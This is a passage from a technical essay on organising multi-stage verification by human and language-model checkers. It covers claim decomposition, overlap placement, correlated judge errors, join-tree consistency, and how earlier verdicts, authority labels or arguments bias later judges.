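Eight of Ought's nine false passes also involved steps that were too complex. A part can be only a few lines long and still require too much judgment for one check. These results may not apply to other kinds of argument, because Ought's staff wrote the claims and chose ones that suited small trees.

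### Splitting a claim into smaller claims

Many fact-checking systems split a statement into smaller claims, search for evidence on each and combine the results. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) compared this approach with checking the statement whole. The table gives some of the paper's results as balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on supported statements and the accuracy on unsupported ones. Guessing scores 50% on this measure.

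| Statements | Checker | Whole | Fewer pieces | More pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims from Wikipedia | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.9% |
| Claims from Wikipedia | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 57.9% |

On the short Wikipedia claims, the finer split helped AlignScore, a weak checker, but hurt the stronger MiniCheck. On the longer ChatGPT answers, both checkers did best with fewer pieces. Besides producing fewer pieces, the coarser splitting method tries to keep only claims that a checker can verify.

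Hu and colleagues found that splitting a statement can damage it. A piece may contain "he" or "this event" without the sentence that shows who or what is meant. The split may also remove a causal link between two facts, repeat the same point or change the meaning.

They describe the trade-off with a formula. Let A(whole) be the checker's accuracy on the whole statement and A(piece) its accuracy on a piece. Let r be the error from searching for evidence once, and E the combined error from splitting the statement and searching for every piece. Splitting helps when

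A(piece) × (1 − E) > A(whole) × (1 − r)

Suppose r is 5% and E is 15%. If a weak checker improves from 70% on whole statements to 85% on pieces, splitting raises the overall result from 67% (0.70 × 0.95) to 72% (0.85 × 0.85). If a strong checker improves only from 90% to 93%, splitting lowers the result from 86% (0.90 × 0.95) to 79% (0.93 × 0.85).

Hu and colleagues varied the length of the statements and the number of claims, but did not measure E directly. They joined up to nine sentences and had GPT-4o split the result into a set number of claims. For each length, the best score came with no more claims than sentences. The checkers in this work are old, and a reviewer who already has the relevant evidence would avoid some of the search errors.

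*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) found that whether splitting a claim helps depends on matching each piece with its own evidence. The researchers split rumours from Twitter into subclaims, and human annotators marked the relevant sentences in news articles and recorded whether each subclaim was true. A language model then judged the original rumour. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.564 when it saw the rumour whole and 0.627 when it was given the subclaims, their correct labels and the evidence for each. When the prompt instead repeated all the evidence after every subclaim, the score was 0.587, and the improvement over 0.564 could be due to chance.

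The labels also mattered. Without them, the score was only 0.549 even with matching evidence. When another run of the model supplied the labels, some of them wrong, the score was 0.596 with matching evidence and 0.434 with repeated evidence. The final judge could ignore the labels, so they were more like hints than fixed verdicts.

Akhter and colleagues put all the subclaims and all the copies of the evidence into one prompt, which made the prompt longer without reducing the number of things the model had to consider. Their poor results with repeated evidence therefore need not conflict with the PaperBench test, where division helped even though every call saw everything.

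Splitting a single decision can lose information even when the judge can see the whole output. Akinwande and colleagues divided each criterion into two to four smaller questions, and a final call combined the answers without rereading the output. This raised Sonnet 4.6's kappa by 0.118 on the main PaperBench attempt, but it lowered agreement in seven of eleven combinations of judge and material, including the legal and clinical tests.

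### Choosing the size of a part

An organiser can often divide the decisions without dividing what the checkers read. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) does this with mathematical proofs. Its system runs up to seven searches for errors, covering the whole proof, each half and each quarter. Every search gets the full problem and proof, with an instruction to focus on its part. A second model then examines each reported error.

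The system caught more invalid proofs at the same false alarm rate when it split proofs into smaller parts, but splitting them into quarters gave most of the gain. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025), which divided proofs into blocks of lines, also found more errors with smaller blocks but used more computation.

These findings suggest a procedure for choosing the size of a part:

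1. **List the decisions.** Write down the specific claims or requirements that checkers must judge, including things that ought to be present. If a decision combines several claims, consider separating them. In the error analysis of *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), some compound claims passed on evidence for only part of what they said.

2. **Keep the whole output available if possible.** Give each checker a group of related decisions and access to everything. If the output is too long, cut it where few claims depend on the other side. Attach the definitions and assumptions that each part needs, since *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) lists shifting definitions and mismatched assumptions among the reasons why a proof can fail even though each section looks plausible.

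3. **Test for missing context.** Have checkers judge a sample of parts alone, and have others judge the same parts with the full output. If the extra text changes many verdicts for good reasons, the parts need more context.

4. **Try several group sizes.** Use decisions with known answers and compare, say, 1, 4, 16 and 32 per checker. Count false passes and false alarms separately. With 100 test decisions per group size, a difference between error rates of 10% and 20% is only about twice its standard error, so smaller differences need a larger test.

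5. **Choose the largest group that does about as well as the best one.** For a 100,000-token output with 120 decisions, single-decision calls read 12 million tokens in total, while groups of 30 read 400,000. If the text itself has to be cut, larger parts also make a shorter chain of fixed verdicts. When no checker recovers from an inherited error, ten parts with e at 4% and twenty parts with e at 2% both leave the last verdict wrong about a third of the time. Halving the parts therefore pays off only if it cuts e by more than about half.

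6. **Repeat the test when the checker or the material changes.** A group size that suits short factual claims may overload the same model on a long contract, and a stronger model may handle more decisions at once.

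## Placing the overlaps between checks

After setting the size of the parts, the organiser chooses which claims to give to more than one checker. This overlap gives the second checker a chance to catch a mistake that the first one missed. It is also how the first verdict reaches the second checker, who may then repeat the mistake.

In the hospital plan, the records check and the appointments check both cover the claim P, "every record is copied before the switch". If the appointments checker examines P afresh, the hospital gets two judgments on it. If that checker has to accept the pass already recorded, P still appears in both checks, but only one person has judged it.

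### What a second look is worth

Suppose a claim contains a fault, and each checker working alone would miss it with probability m. The second checker adopts the first verdict with probability a and otherwise judges the claim independently. The chance that both miss the fault is

m × (a + (1 − a) × m)

The first m is the chance that the first checker misses the fault. The term in brackets is the chance that the second checker then passes the claim too, either by adopting the first verdict or by missing the fault independently. In the table, m is 20%. The last column assumes that each checker working alone rejects 5% of sound claims, and that one rejection is enough to fail a claim.

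| Second checker adopts the first verdict | Both miss a fault | A sound claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 4% | 10% |
| Half the time | 12% | 7% |
| Always | 20% | 5% |

If the second checker always adopts the first verdict, the second check adds nothing. Fixing a verdict forces every later checker to adopt it, so an organiser who wants a real second check has to get it before fixing the verdict. If later checkers can see the earlier verdict but may disagree with it, their checks will usually add something, but less than independent checks would, because people and language models often defer to a judgment they have seen.

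A second look prevents more wrong verdicts when many later verdicts rely on the claim being checked. In the earlier branching example, where each verdict fed three others and t was 0.5, one wrong verdict at the top led to 8.1 wrong verdicts in total, while one at the bottom affected nothing else. An independent second look cuts the chance of missing a fault by 16 percentage points, so it prevents about 1.3 wrong verdicts per fault at the top (0.16 × 8.1), compared with 0.16 at the bottom. An organiser who can arrange only a few overlaps should put them on shared definitions and assumptions first.

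### Checkers with the same blind spots

The 4% figure assumes that the two checkers err independently. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means no link and 1 means that they always err together, the chance that both miss the fault is

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

With m at 20% and ρ at 0.5, this comes to 12%, the same as when the second checker adopts the first verdict half the time. Here, though, the second checker has never seen the first verdict.

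Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this correlation for LLM judges that had to pick the better of two AI responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies, and each was right 91–93% of the time. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. If two checkers each missed 20% of faults and their errors had the same correlation, about 13% of faults would get past both.

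A weaker second checker may do better if it misses different faults from the first. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones. If the second checker misses 35% of faults but has a correlation of 0.07 with the first, about 8% of faults escape both. The weaker checker is likely to raise more false alarms, since the small models were wrong on about a third of the comparisons.

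Adding more checkers to the same overlap soon stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts n correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

By this measure, nine judges count as about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. When all nine gave the same answer, they matched the majority of 100 human annotators 90.9% of the time. Independent judges of the same quality would have been right almost every time they all agreed. The annotators disagreed with each other on many of the sentence pairs, so unanimous judges may be more reliable on clear-cut claims.

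### Three verdicts on one weekend

Overlaps also let a supervisor compare verdicts with one another. But verdicts can agree on everything they share and still be impossible to combine.

Suppose a plan puts each of three events, X, Y and Z, on Saturday or Sunday. One checker finds that X and Y are on the same day, a second finds that Y and Z are on the same day, and a third finds that X and Z are on different days.

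| Verdicts combined | A weekend that fits |
|---|---|
| X–Y and Y–Z | All three on Saturday |
| X–Y and X–Z | X and Y on Saturday, Z on Sunday |
| Y–Z and X–Z | X on Saturday, Y and Z on Sunday |
| All three | None |

The X–Y and Y–Z checks share event Y, and both allow it to fall on either day. The same is true of the other two pairs of checks, one of which shares Z and the other X. A supervisor who compares the checks two at a time will therefore find no disagreement.

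Comparing larger groups doesn't solve the problem in general. For example, if ten events are arranged in a ring, and nine neighbouring pairs are judged to share a day while the tenth is judged not to, the ten verdicts contradict each other even though any nine of them are consistent. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) uses a similar construction to prove that no fixed group size is always enough.

Heng also points out that people miss this kind of conflict when they compare what each considers possible. If each checker had to name an actual day for both events, at least two of them would name different days for the same event. Checkers should therefore record the specific value wherever the output gives one. Some verdicts have no specific value to record, such as a finding that two chapters use a term in the same sense.

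### When agreement on the overlaps is enough

Database designers faced the same problem around 1980. A database spreads its facts over several tables that share columns, much as checks share claims. The designers wanted to know when tables that match on their shared columns could all come from one complete table. *Properties of acyclic database schemes*, by Beeri, Fagin and colleagues, described a class of "acyclic" designs with many convenient properties. *On the Desirability of Acyclic Database Schemes* (1983), by four members of the same group, showed that matching tables can always come from one complete table if and only if the design is acyclic.

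The condition is easiest to state with a *join tree*. This is a drawing with one point for each check, in which lines connect all the points without forming loops. If two checks cover the same claim, every check on the path between them must also cover that claim.

Two checks agree on an overlap when they leave exactly the same possibilities open for whatever they share. If the checks have a join tree, verdicts that agree on every overlap can all be true together. Without a join tree, verdicts can agree on every overlap and still conflict.

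The weekend checks have no join tree. A tree connecting three checks has to be a line with one check in the middle. If Y–Z is in the middle, X appears in the checks at both ends but not in the one between them. Putting either of the other checks in the middle causes the same problem with a different event.

Ullman, a member of the 1981 group, gives a simple test for larger schemes. List the claims that each check covers, and repeat two steps:

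1. Cross out any claim that appears in only one check.
2. Cross out any check whose remaining claims all appear in another check.

An organiser can test for a join tree by repeatedly crossing out any event that appears in only one check and any check that lies inside another. A join tree exists if and only if this leaves a single empty check. In the weekend example, every event appears in two checks and no check lies inside another, so nothing can be crossed out and there is no join tree. The test needs only the list of claims, so the organiser can run it before anyone starts checking.

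The hospital plan passes the test. The appointments check goes in the middle because it shares P with the records check and Q ("no appointment is lost") with the appendix check.

A supervisor can find the conflict in that plan by comparing neighbouring checks along the tree. The records verdict requires P to be true, while "if P, then Q" also allows cases where P is false, so the supervisor strikes out those cases. In the only remaining case, Q is true, but the appendix verdict requires Q to be false. Each comparison involves only two checks, but the supervisor has to use the result of the first comparison in the second.

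The condition also applies to checkers who give probabilities. In *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings*, Atserias and Kolaitis (2020) point out that Vorob'ev proved a version for probability distributions in 1962, two decades before the database work. They prove a general theorem that covers both cases.

A join tree protects only against hidden contradictions, so verdicts that are consistent with each other may still all be wrong. The method also depends on checkers recording what they have left open about each shared claim, and a "pass" on a whole section doesn't include that information.

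### Hidden conflicts in real networks

Heng, of the company Tote AI, looked for such conflicts in public data about *ontologies*, which are structured vocabularies for a subject. In an annual competition, software systems match equivalent terms across seven ontologies about academic conferences, comparing two ontologies at a time. A collision occurs when a chain of "same as" links through other ontologies equates two different terms from one ontology. In one common case, the links equated "Author" with "Author of paper".

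Of the 45 complete networks that matching systems produced from 2018 to 2024, 23 contained a collision that no comparison of two ontologies could reveal. In 2025, the networks of five of the seven systems did too. A collision suggests, but does not prove, that a link is wrong. In the 2025 data, 41.7% of the links in these chains were missing from the competition's reference answers, compared with 27.0% of other links. The reference answers are incomplete, so some of the missing links may be correct.

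Heng then gave language-model agents 40 matching tasks that contained a hidden conflict. A single agent given all the candidate links and the rules they had to satisfy resolved every conflict. When separate calls to the same model each handled one pair of ontologies, 9 of the 40 merged results contained a conflict. Checking each pair found none of these, while checking the whole network found all nine. Heng had selected tasks with a conflict in them, so 9 in 40 does not estimate how often such errors occur in ordinary matching tasks.

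Removing the conflicts made the results worse. Heng's system reported each conflict to every agent involved, and each agent deleted its own link. The agents removed 47 links to fix nine conflicts, although one deletion per conflict would have been enough. The average F1 score fell from 0.796 to 0.774, slightly below the score with the conflicts left in.

The experiment shows how separate judgments can fail to fit together, though its agents did not receive one another's decisions as fixed verdicts. The same problem can occur with fixed verdicts if later checkers see only the verdicts that bear directly on their own part.

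### Dealing with a loop

The most direct remedy is to have one checker consider X, Y and Z together. In a database lecture, Suciu (2026) shows that adding a table with all three columns to such a loop makes the design acyclic. This wide check goes in the middle of the tree, and the narrower checks connect to it. But it gives one person or model more to judge, which can bring back the overload that dividing the work was supposed to prevent.

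A long loop can be split into small checks that form a join tree. For ten events in a ring, the organiser can use eight checks of three events each, with event 1 in every check. The first covers events 1, 2 and 3, the second covers 1, 3 and 4, and so on up to 1, 9 and 10. If the claims are more densely connected, some checks have to cover more claims, and the work can grow quickly. Three two-way choices have 8 combinations, ten have 1,024 and twenty have about a million.

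The organiser can also make one checker responsible for all the shared claims and have the others compare their work with that checker's. This hub-and-spoke arrangement is always a join tree. The central checker needs the claims themselves, not just summaries, and its mistakes can reach every other check.

Removing an overlap also breaks the loop, but it can hide the conflict instead of resolving it. If nobody compares X with Z, the two remaining verdicts about the weekend are consistent, and the mistake may stay in the plan.

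Keeping the loop and testing it afterwards sometimes takes less work. For verdicts such as "same day" and "different day", a supervisor can put one event on Saturday and follow just enough verdicts to give every other event a day. The supervisor then tests the remaining verdicts against those days. With n connected events and v verdicts, v − n + 1 verdicts remain to test, which is one in the weekend example and 31 for 50 events with 80 verdicts.

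The same method works for unit conversions. In one of Heng's examples, one agent converts metres to millimetres, a second converts millimetres to inches by dividing by 25 instead of 25.4, and a third converts the result back to metres. Each step looks plausible, but one metre comes back as 1.016 metres. In a test with 600 planted errors, this method caught them all, while checking only the loops with up to six links missed a third of them.

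Claims in ordinary language are harder to test this way. In *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026) ask a language model whether a group of claims can all be true. If they can't, the method splits the group in half and searches each half for the conflict. If each half is consistent on its own, the method keeps one half in the check while narrowing down the other, so that it can find conflicts between claims in different halves.

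With a perfect judge, the number of questions grows roughly in proportion to k × log n, where k is the number of claims in the conflict and n is the number in the whole set. Finding three conflicting claims among 1,000 would take a few dozen questions, whereas checking every group of three would take about 166 million. Real judges make mistakes, but the method still kept many more valid claims than asking a model about the whole set at once. Finding a conflict does not show which verdict to withdraw, and finding the smallest set of verdicts to withdraw can be very hard in a large network.

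Judgments around a loop can also conflict when each one is sound. In medicine, trials that compare drug A with B, B with C, and A with C can each be well run and still give conflicting results when researchers combine them, perhaps because they enrolled different kinds of patients. Mishra (2026), in *Local verification cannot detect non-transportability*, uses a mathematical model and simulations to argue that the remedy for a persistent conflict of this kind is narrower categories. In the hospital plan, "patient record" might include appointments in one section but not in another. The organiser would then need to separate the two meanings and send the affected claims back to the checkers.

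## Deciding what a later checker is shown

When two checks share a claim, the organiser has to decide how much of the first checker's work to show the second. In the hospital plan, the organiser could tell the appendix checker nothing about P ("every record is copied before the switch"), or could say that P passed and order the checker to accept that verdict. There are several options in between.

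| What the later checker receives | Example | Likely effect on the carry-over rate (t) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The appendix alone | Lowest, though the checker may repeat the mistake unaided |
| A pointer | "Section 3 covers copying" | Low, unless the decisive passage is elsewhere |
| The evidence | The copying schedule and test logs | Low, if the selection is fair |
| The reasons | "Every table has a copy job on Friday" | Could go either way |
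| The verdict | "P: pass" | Higher, especially for close calls |
| The verdict and an order to accept it | "P: pass. Treat this as settled." | Close to 1 wherever the part depends on P |

The hardest decision is whether to show a later checker the reasons for earlier verdicts. A reason such as "Every table has a copy job on Friday" may prompt an alert checker to ask about the entries that nurses make on Friday evening, but it may also reassure someone who would otherwise have looked.

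Showing a later checker less information takes more time or raises the checker's own error rate (e). In most experiments on this choice, the later checker could reject earlier verdicts, so the results probably understate t for fixed verdicts.

### Showing the verdict

An earlier score can sway a judge even when it contains no information. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight language models score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a "prior score". The researchers drew that score at random from the range below 4 and did not tell the judges it was random.

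Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average when they saw a prior score. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points, GPT-4.1's by 0.41, and Llama-3.3-70B's by 0.03. The share of texts that passed dropped by 22 percentage points with Claude as the judge and by 14 with GPT-4.1.

All the prior scores were failing ones, so this test shows how an earlier rejection can lead to false alarms but not how an earlier pass can lead to false passes. The value of the prior score may also matter less than whether the checker is shown one. On one creative writing task, GPT-4.1's average score fell from 5.00 to 4.36 when a prior score was shown, and the drop was almost the same whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9.

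Kapetanovic and colleagues also used 441 real messages from a system that checks whether marketing campaigns follow the rules. People had labelled each message compliant, drifting from the rules or prohibited. An older AI classifier had labelled about half of them correctly. GPT-4.1 then judged the messages with and without an earlier label in the prompt.

For the 222 messages the classifier got wrong, the earlier label was its real mistake, and for the other 219, the researchers supplied a wrong label. They also tried an instruction to analyse each message step by step and a warning to disregard earlier results.

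| Added instruction | Classifier's errors corrected, no label shown | Classifier's errors corrected, wrong label shown | Judge's right answers that changed to the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 11.3% | 10.2% |
| Work step by step | 36.9% | 22.5% | 13.4% |
| Disregard earlier results | 29.7% | 22.5% | 4.3% |

With no added instruction, the wrong label blocked 48% of the corrections that the judge would otherwise have made. It also changed 17 (10.18%) of the 167 judgments that had been right without it.

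The results also give a rough idea of t. When GPT-4.1 saw a wrong label, it misjudged 32% of the messages the classifier had got right and 89% of those the classifier had got wrong. The 89% figure is the better guide to a real scheme, because genuine mistakes tend to fall on difficult parts. But the label accounts for only a little of that figure, since GPT-4.1 misjudged 78% of the same messages without seeing any label.

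### Warnings and labels of authority

The warning worked fairly well on the marketing messages. With it, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the messages that the classifier had got right was 74.4%, whether or not GPT-4.1 was shown a wrong label. Step-by-step reasoning was less useful. It lowered accuracy on these messages from 76.3% to 68.0% when no label was shown, and a wrong label lowered it further, to 62.6%.

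Neither the warning nor the instruction to reason step by step helped when GPT-4.1 scored a summary. Seeing a low earlier score lowered the model's own score by 0.43 points under the ordinary prompt, 0.46 with the warning and 0.63 with step-by-step reasoning. This test used only one summary, but it shows that a warning can fail on one task after working on another. If the checker doesn't need the earlier result, leaving it out is more reliable.

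A record that looks official can have a much larger effect. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked judges to review answers that cited technical standards for the internet. Some cited a standard that a newer one had replaced. The judges received the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards, which were usually enough to work out that the cited one was out of date.

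The researchers then added a line from a record of replacements. They had deleted the entries for 24 replaced standards, so the line wrongly listed each one as "in force". The table shows how many of the 24 outdated citations each judge caught.

| Judge | Documents only | With the "in force" line | Line presented as an unverified note | Line with a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
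| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Gemini missed 23 of the 24 faults when it saw the line, so its t was about 96%, although it had the evidence and was free to object. A fixed verdict could have caused at most one more miss. In nearly all the missed cases, the judges raised no concern of any kind.

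Changing the line to "no replacement recorded" recovered few of the lost catches, although that wording was true. An organiser should therefore be careful with entries such as "no problems found", which a later checker may read as a pass even for claims the earlier checker never looked at.

Presenting the "in force" line as unverified, or warning that the record was incomplete, led every judge except Gemma to catch most of the errors the line had made it miss. False alarms also returned. Shah and colleagues included 48 answers that cited a standard which a newer one had updated but not replaced. GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected eight of these when it saw only the documents, none when it also saw the "in force" line, and ten when that line was presented as an unverified note. The judges seem to have gone back to ignoring the record instead of weighing it against the documents.

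### Showing the reasons

A short argument can make a wrong verdict more persuasive. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (Tang and Lin, 2026), language models answered yes-or-no questions about excerpts from medical, scientific and legal texts. They were then told that another assistant disagreed and given a chance to change their answers. The other assistant always took the opposite side, whether the model had been right or wrong.

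Models reversed 12.7 to 35.6 percentage points more of their answers when a supposed specialist who disagreed with them also gave a short argument. The prompts also differed in the amount of filler text, so the argument may not account for the whole increase. The specialist label had its own effect, as GPT-4o-mini abandoned 16.9% of its right answers after a bare contradiction from a specialist, compared with 10.0% when the source was anonymous.

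Stating that the source could be mistaken helped. Adding the words "but they may be wrong" cut the share of answers that Claude Sonnet 4 reversed from 7.8% to 1.4%. Tang and Lin also told models to change an answer only if the excerpt itself supported the change. When the contradiction came without an argument, this instruction reduced the number of right answers abandoned by three models from 171 to 76. It helped less when the contradiction came with an argument. Claude Sonnet 4's reversals towards a wrong answer fell only from 24.7% to 20.2%, and four newer models showed no clear improvement.

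Tang and Lin give a simple condition for when changing answers improves accuracy:

(share of wrong answers corrected) / (share of right answers abandoned) > (share right at first) / (share wrong at first)

In one test, 91.8% of GPT-4o-mini's first answers were right. After a specialist disagreed and gave reasons, it corrected 70.0% of its wrong answers and abandoned 27.7% of its right ones. The correction rate was 2.5 times the abandonment rate, but it had to be more than 11.2 times as high for accuracy to rise, because the model started with 11.2 right answers for every wrong one. Corrections added 5.7 percentage points to accuracy and abandoned answers removed 25.4, a net loss of 19.7.

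The required ratio would be lower in most checking schemes, because an earlier verdict contradicts the later checker only some of the time, and more often when the later checker is wrong. Suppose two checkers are each right 90% of the time on pass-or-fail questions and err independently. In 9% of cases only the first is wrong, and in another 9% only the second is wrong. When they disagree, the second checker is therefore right half the time, and the required ratio falls to 1. The losses Tang and Lin report show how easily an argument can move a model, but they don't predict how much harm disagreement would do in a real review.

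### Showing verdicts on similar parts

If a hospital plan has a section for each ward, an organiser might show later checkers how colleagues judged the earlier wards. This should help them apply the same standard. But those decisions can affect a checker differently from the facts about the earlier wards.

*Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied requests for refunds, claims and similar benefits under nine public policies. It used 65 borderline requests, which the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved on some tries and denied on others. In one, a customer wanted a refund for a computer game after an update removed an advertised feature. The customer had played for three hours, but the policy guaranteed refunds only for under two hours of play.

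Before deciding, the model saw three past cases that were nearly identical to the request. The researchers changed only the decisions recorded for these cases. DeepSeek approved the game refund in none of six tries when all three cases were marked "deny", but approved it every time when all three were marked "approve".

The table gives DeepSeek's approval rate over all 65 requests. The columns separate past cases by whether the person who wrote them judged that they deserved approval or denial under the policy.

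| Decision recorded for the past cases | Past cases that deserved approval | Past cases that deserved denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Switching the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised approval by an average of 41.7 percentage points, and by 32.7 points in GPT-5.6 Luna. Other models may give less weight to past decisions.

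The facts of past cases had the opposite effect. DeepSeek's approval rate was 26.2 percentage points lower after it saw past cases that deserved approval, with the decisions hidden. Three hours of play may look excessive next to three customers who played for less than two. The drop was about the same for requests that human annotators would approve (24.6 points) as for those they would deny (23.3 points), so it wasn't a sensible correction. Removing verdicts from earlier examples therefore doesn't make the examples neutral.

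The recorded decisions mattered much less when the past cases were less similar to the request. In a separate run, switching the decisions moved approval by 42.7 points when the past cases were near-copies of the request, but by only 9.0 points when they were near-copies of a different request under the same policy. The effect of the facts shrank less, from 29.0 to 22.3 points. The decisions also mattered less when the request was clearer. With past cases from a different request, switching the decisions moved approval by 4.0 points on 72 requests that were mostly clear-cut for DeepSeek, compared with 11.5 points on the borderline ones.

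Yao and colleagues then tried to protect the model from mistakes in a store of past cases. They reversed a quarter of the stored decisions to create mistakes. Before showing a case, they had a language model decide it again from its facts and replaced the stored decision with the new one.

Four versions of the method removed an estimated 31% to 50% of the influence of wrong decisions, less than the hoped-for minimum of 70%. The model that redecided the cases made its own mistakes, which also influenced the next decision.

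A further analysis measured only the influence of the reversed decisions. Showing DeepSeek these decisions moved its own by 18.3 points in their direction when the reversals were random, and by 40.2 points when they targeted the cases most likely to come up. Deciding the cases again reduced this shift to at most 9.8 points in either situation. Hiding the decisions and showing only the facts reduced it to 2.9 points with random reversals and 16.7 with targeted ones. An organiser who expects only scattered mistakes may therefore do about as well by hiding old decisions as by checking them again.

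### Keeping checkers apart

People can also get stuck on a predecessor's mistake. In a 2010 study, *Exploring Iterative and Parallel Human Computation Processes*, Little, Chilton and colleagues paid online workers to decipher 12 passages of very blurry text. Sixteen workers attempted each passage alone. Another sixteen worked on it in sequence, each starting with the latest guess for each word already filled in and free to change any guess.

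The most common guesses were right for 65% of words when workers saw earlier guesses and 62% when they did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But some sequences of workers failed badly. One settled on "Please do ask about anything you need" for a passage that began "Please do not touch anything in this house". After sixteen workers, it had only 30% of the words right, although several people working alone had read the passage almost perfectly. The wrong words made some sense together, so later workers mostly built on them.

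Little and colleagues suggest starting several sequences separately and continuing only the best one. They also propose hiding the existing guesses for some words at random. The organiser could likewise hide earlier verdicts from some checkers at random, which would provide a steady supply of independent judgments to compare with the rest. But the experiment involved producing text, and workers who only pass or fail finished work may behave differently.

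*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of isolation in language models. A model from the Claude 1.3 generation answered multiple-choice questions in three ways. It reasoned through the whole question, split it into subquestions within one conversation, or answered each subquestion in a separate conversation and then combined the answers. The researchers sometimes added a remark from the user suggesting a wrong answer.

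| Method | Accuracy without the suggestion | Loss of accuracy with the suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning through the whole question | 86.0% | 21.3 points |
| Subquestions in one conversation | 85.6% | 29.1 points |
| Subquestions in separate conversations | 81.8% | 9.2 points |

Splitting the question into subquestions did not protect against the suggestion while it remained in view. Answering the subquestions in separate conversations kept the suggestion out of view but lowered ordinary accuracy by about four points. Some subquestions made no sense without the missing context.

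Mistakes in subanswers can still change the final answer when each subquestion is answered in a separate conversation. Radhakrishnan and colleagues planted an error in one step and had the model continue from there. The final answer changed in 33.6% of cases with separate conversations, compared with 9.6% when the model had reasoned through the whole question. Keeping checkers apart blocks influence from outside their own parts, but whoever combines their results may then rely more heavily on those results.

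### Giving a pointer instead of a verdict

An earlier check can save a later checker time by showing where to look. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, use local checks in this way. Their system looks for *hallucinations*, which here means statements in an AI answer that contradict the source documents or have no support in them. It works in three steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into separate claims.
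2. The model compares each claim with overlapping passages from the documents and records whether each passage supports it, contradicts it or does neither.
3. The model judges each claim again with the full documents in view and has to find its own evidence.

If a passage seemed in the second step to support or contradict the claim, the final judge receives that passage as a starting point but doesn't count the earlier result as evidence. If no passage settled the claim, the judge receives no location and searches from the beginning.

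In one example, an AI answer claimed that new users who had verified their identity could extend a free trial by seven days. Three sentences together supported this claim, but no single passage contained all three, so every local check found too little evidence. The final judge combined the sentences and accepted the claim. If the local verdicts had been fixed, the claim would have been wrongly flagged as unsupported.

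Yu and colleagues also ran the system without the last step, which made the local verdicts final and so comes fairly close to a test of fixing them. On 408 answers, adding the last step raised the share of faulty answers that the system caught from 65.5% to 71.8% and left precision almost unchanged. On a larger set of 2,675 answers, it raised the share caught from 88.1% to 92.0% but lowered precision from 81.1% to 78.1%.

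The final reading therefore catches more faults but sometimes raises more false alarms. The researchers did not test a final judge with no pointers or one that saw only the verdicts, so the comparison does not show how much the pointers helped. A pointer could also mislead a checker who reads only the suggested passage. In the hospital plan, a pointer to the section on copying would be little use if the problem was in the nurses' evening schedule.

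### When sharing verdicts is worth it

Sharing verdicts can help checkers stay consistent. If one checker has decided that "patient record" includes appointments, the others should probably use the same meaning, even if another choice would have been equally reasonable. If they can't see that decision, they may pass sections that don't fit together. Yao and colleagues cite research by Chen and Zhang in which past decisions guided judgments better than general rules did in most of the communities studied.

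Sharing earlier verdicts also saves time. In a study by Little and colleagues, workers spent an average of 130 seconds on a passage when they could see earlier guesses and 159 seconds when they could not, a saving of 18%. The saving could be much larger where each part relies on many others.

Seeing good earlier verdicts can make a later checker more accurate. Kapetanovic and colleagues note that earlier scores can help human raters whose own ratings vary a lot. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both caught all 48 outdated citations when shown a correct record, up from 46 and 37. Every judge also raised fewer false alarms on updated standards.

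Whether sharing helps overall depends on how often the earlier verdicts are wrong. Let q be that share, and let m be the chance that a checker working alone makes a mistake. Showing the earlier verdict reduces mistakes when

(1 − q) × e + q × t < m

Gemini missed 10.4% of outdated citations when it saw the documents alone, none with a correct record and 96% with a wrong one. The record therefore helps Gemini only if fewer than about 11% of the record's entries for replaced standards are wrong. The same calculation gives limits of about 7% for GPT-5.5, 34% for Gemma and 37% for Claude Opus 4.5. These limits are rough because they come from a few dozen citations and leave out false alarms, but they show why a strong checker needs a more accurate record than a weak one for sharing to help.

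An organiser can keep some of these benefits by delaying the earlier verdict. The later checker starts with a pointer and the evidence, records a judgment on the shared claim, and only then sees the earlier verdict. This takes longer than accepting that verdict, but it gives the organiser two separate judgments to compare. For agreed definitions, where consistency matters more than a second opinion, the organiser can show the earlier decision from the start.

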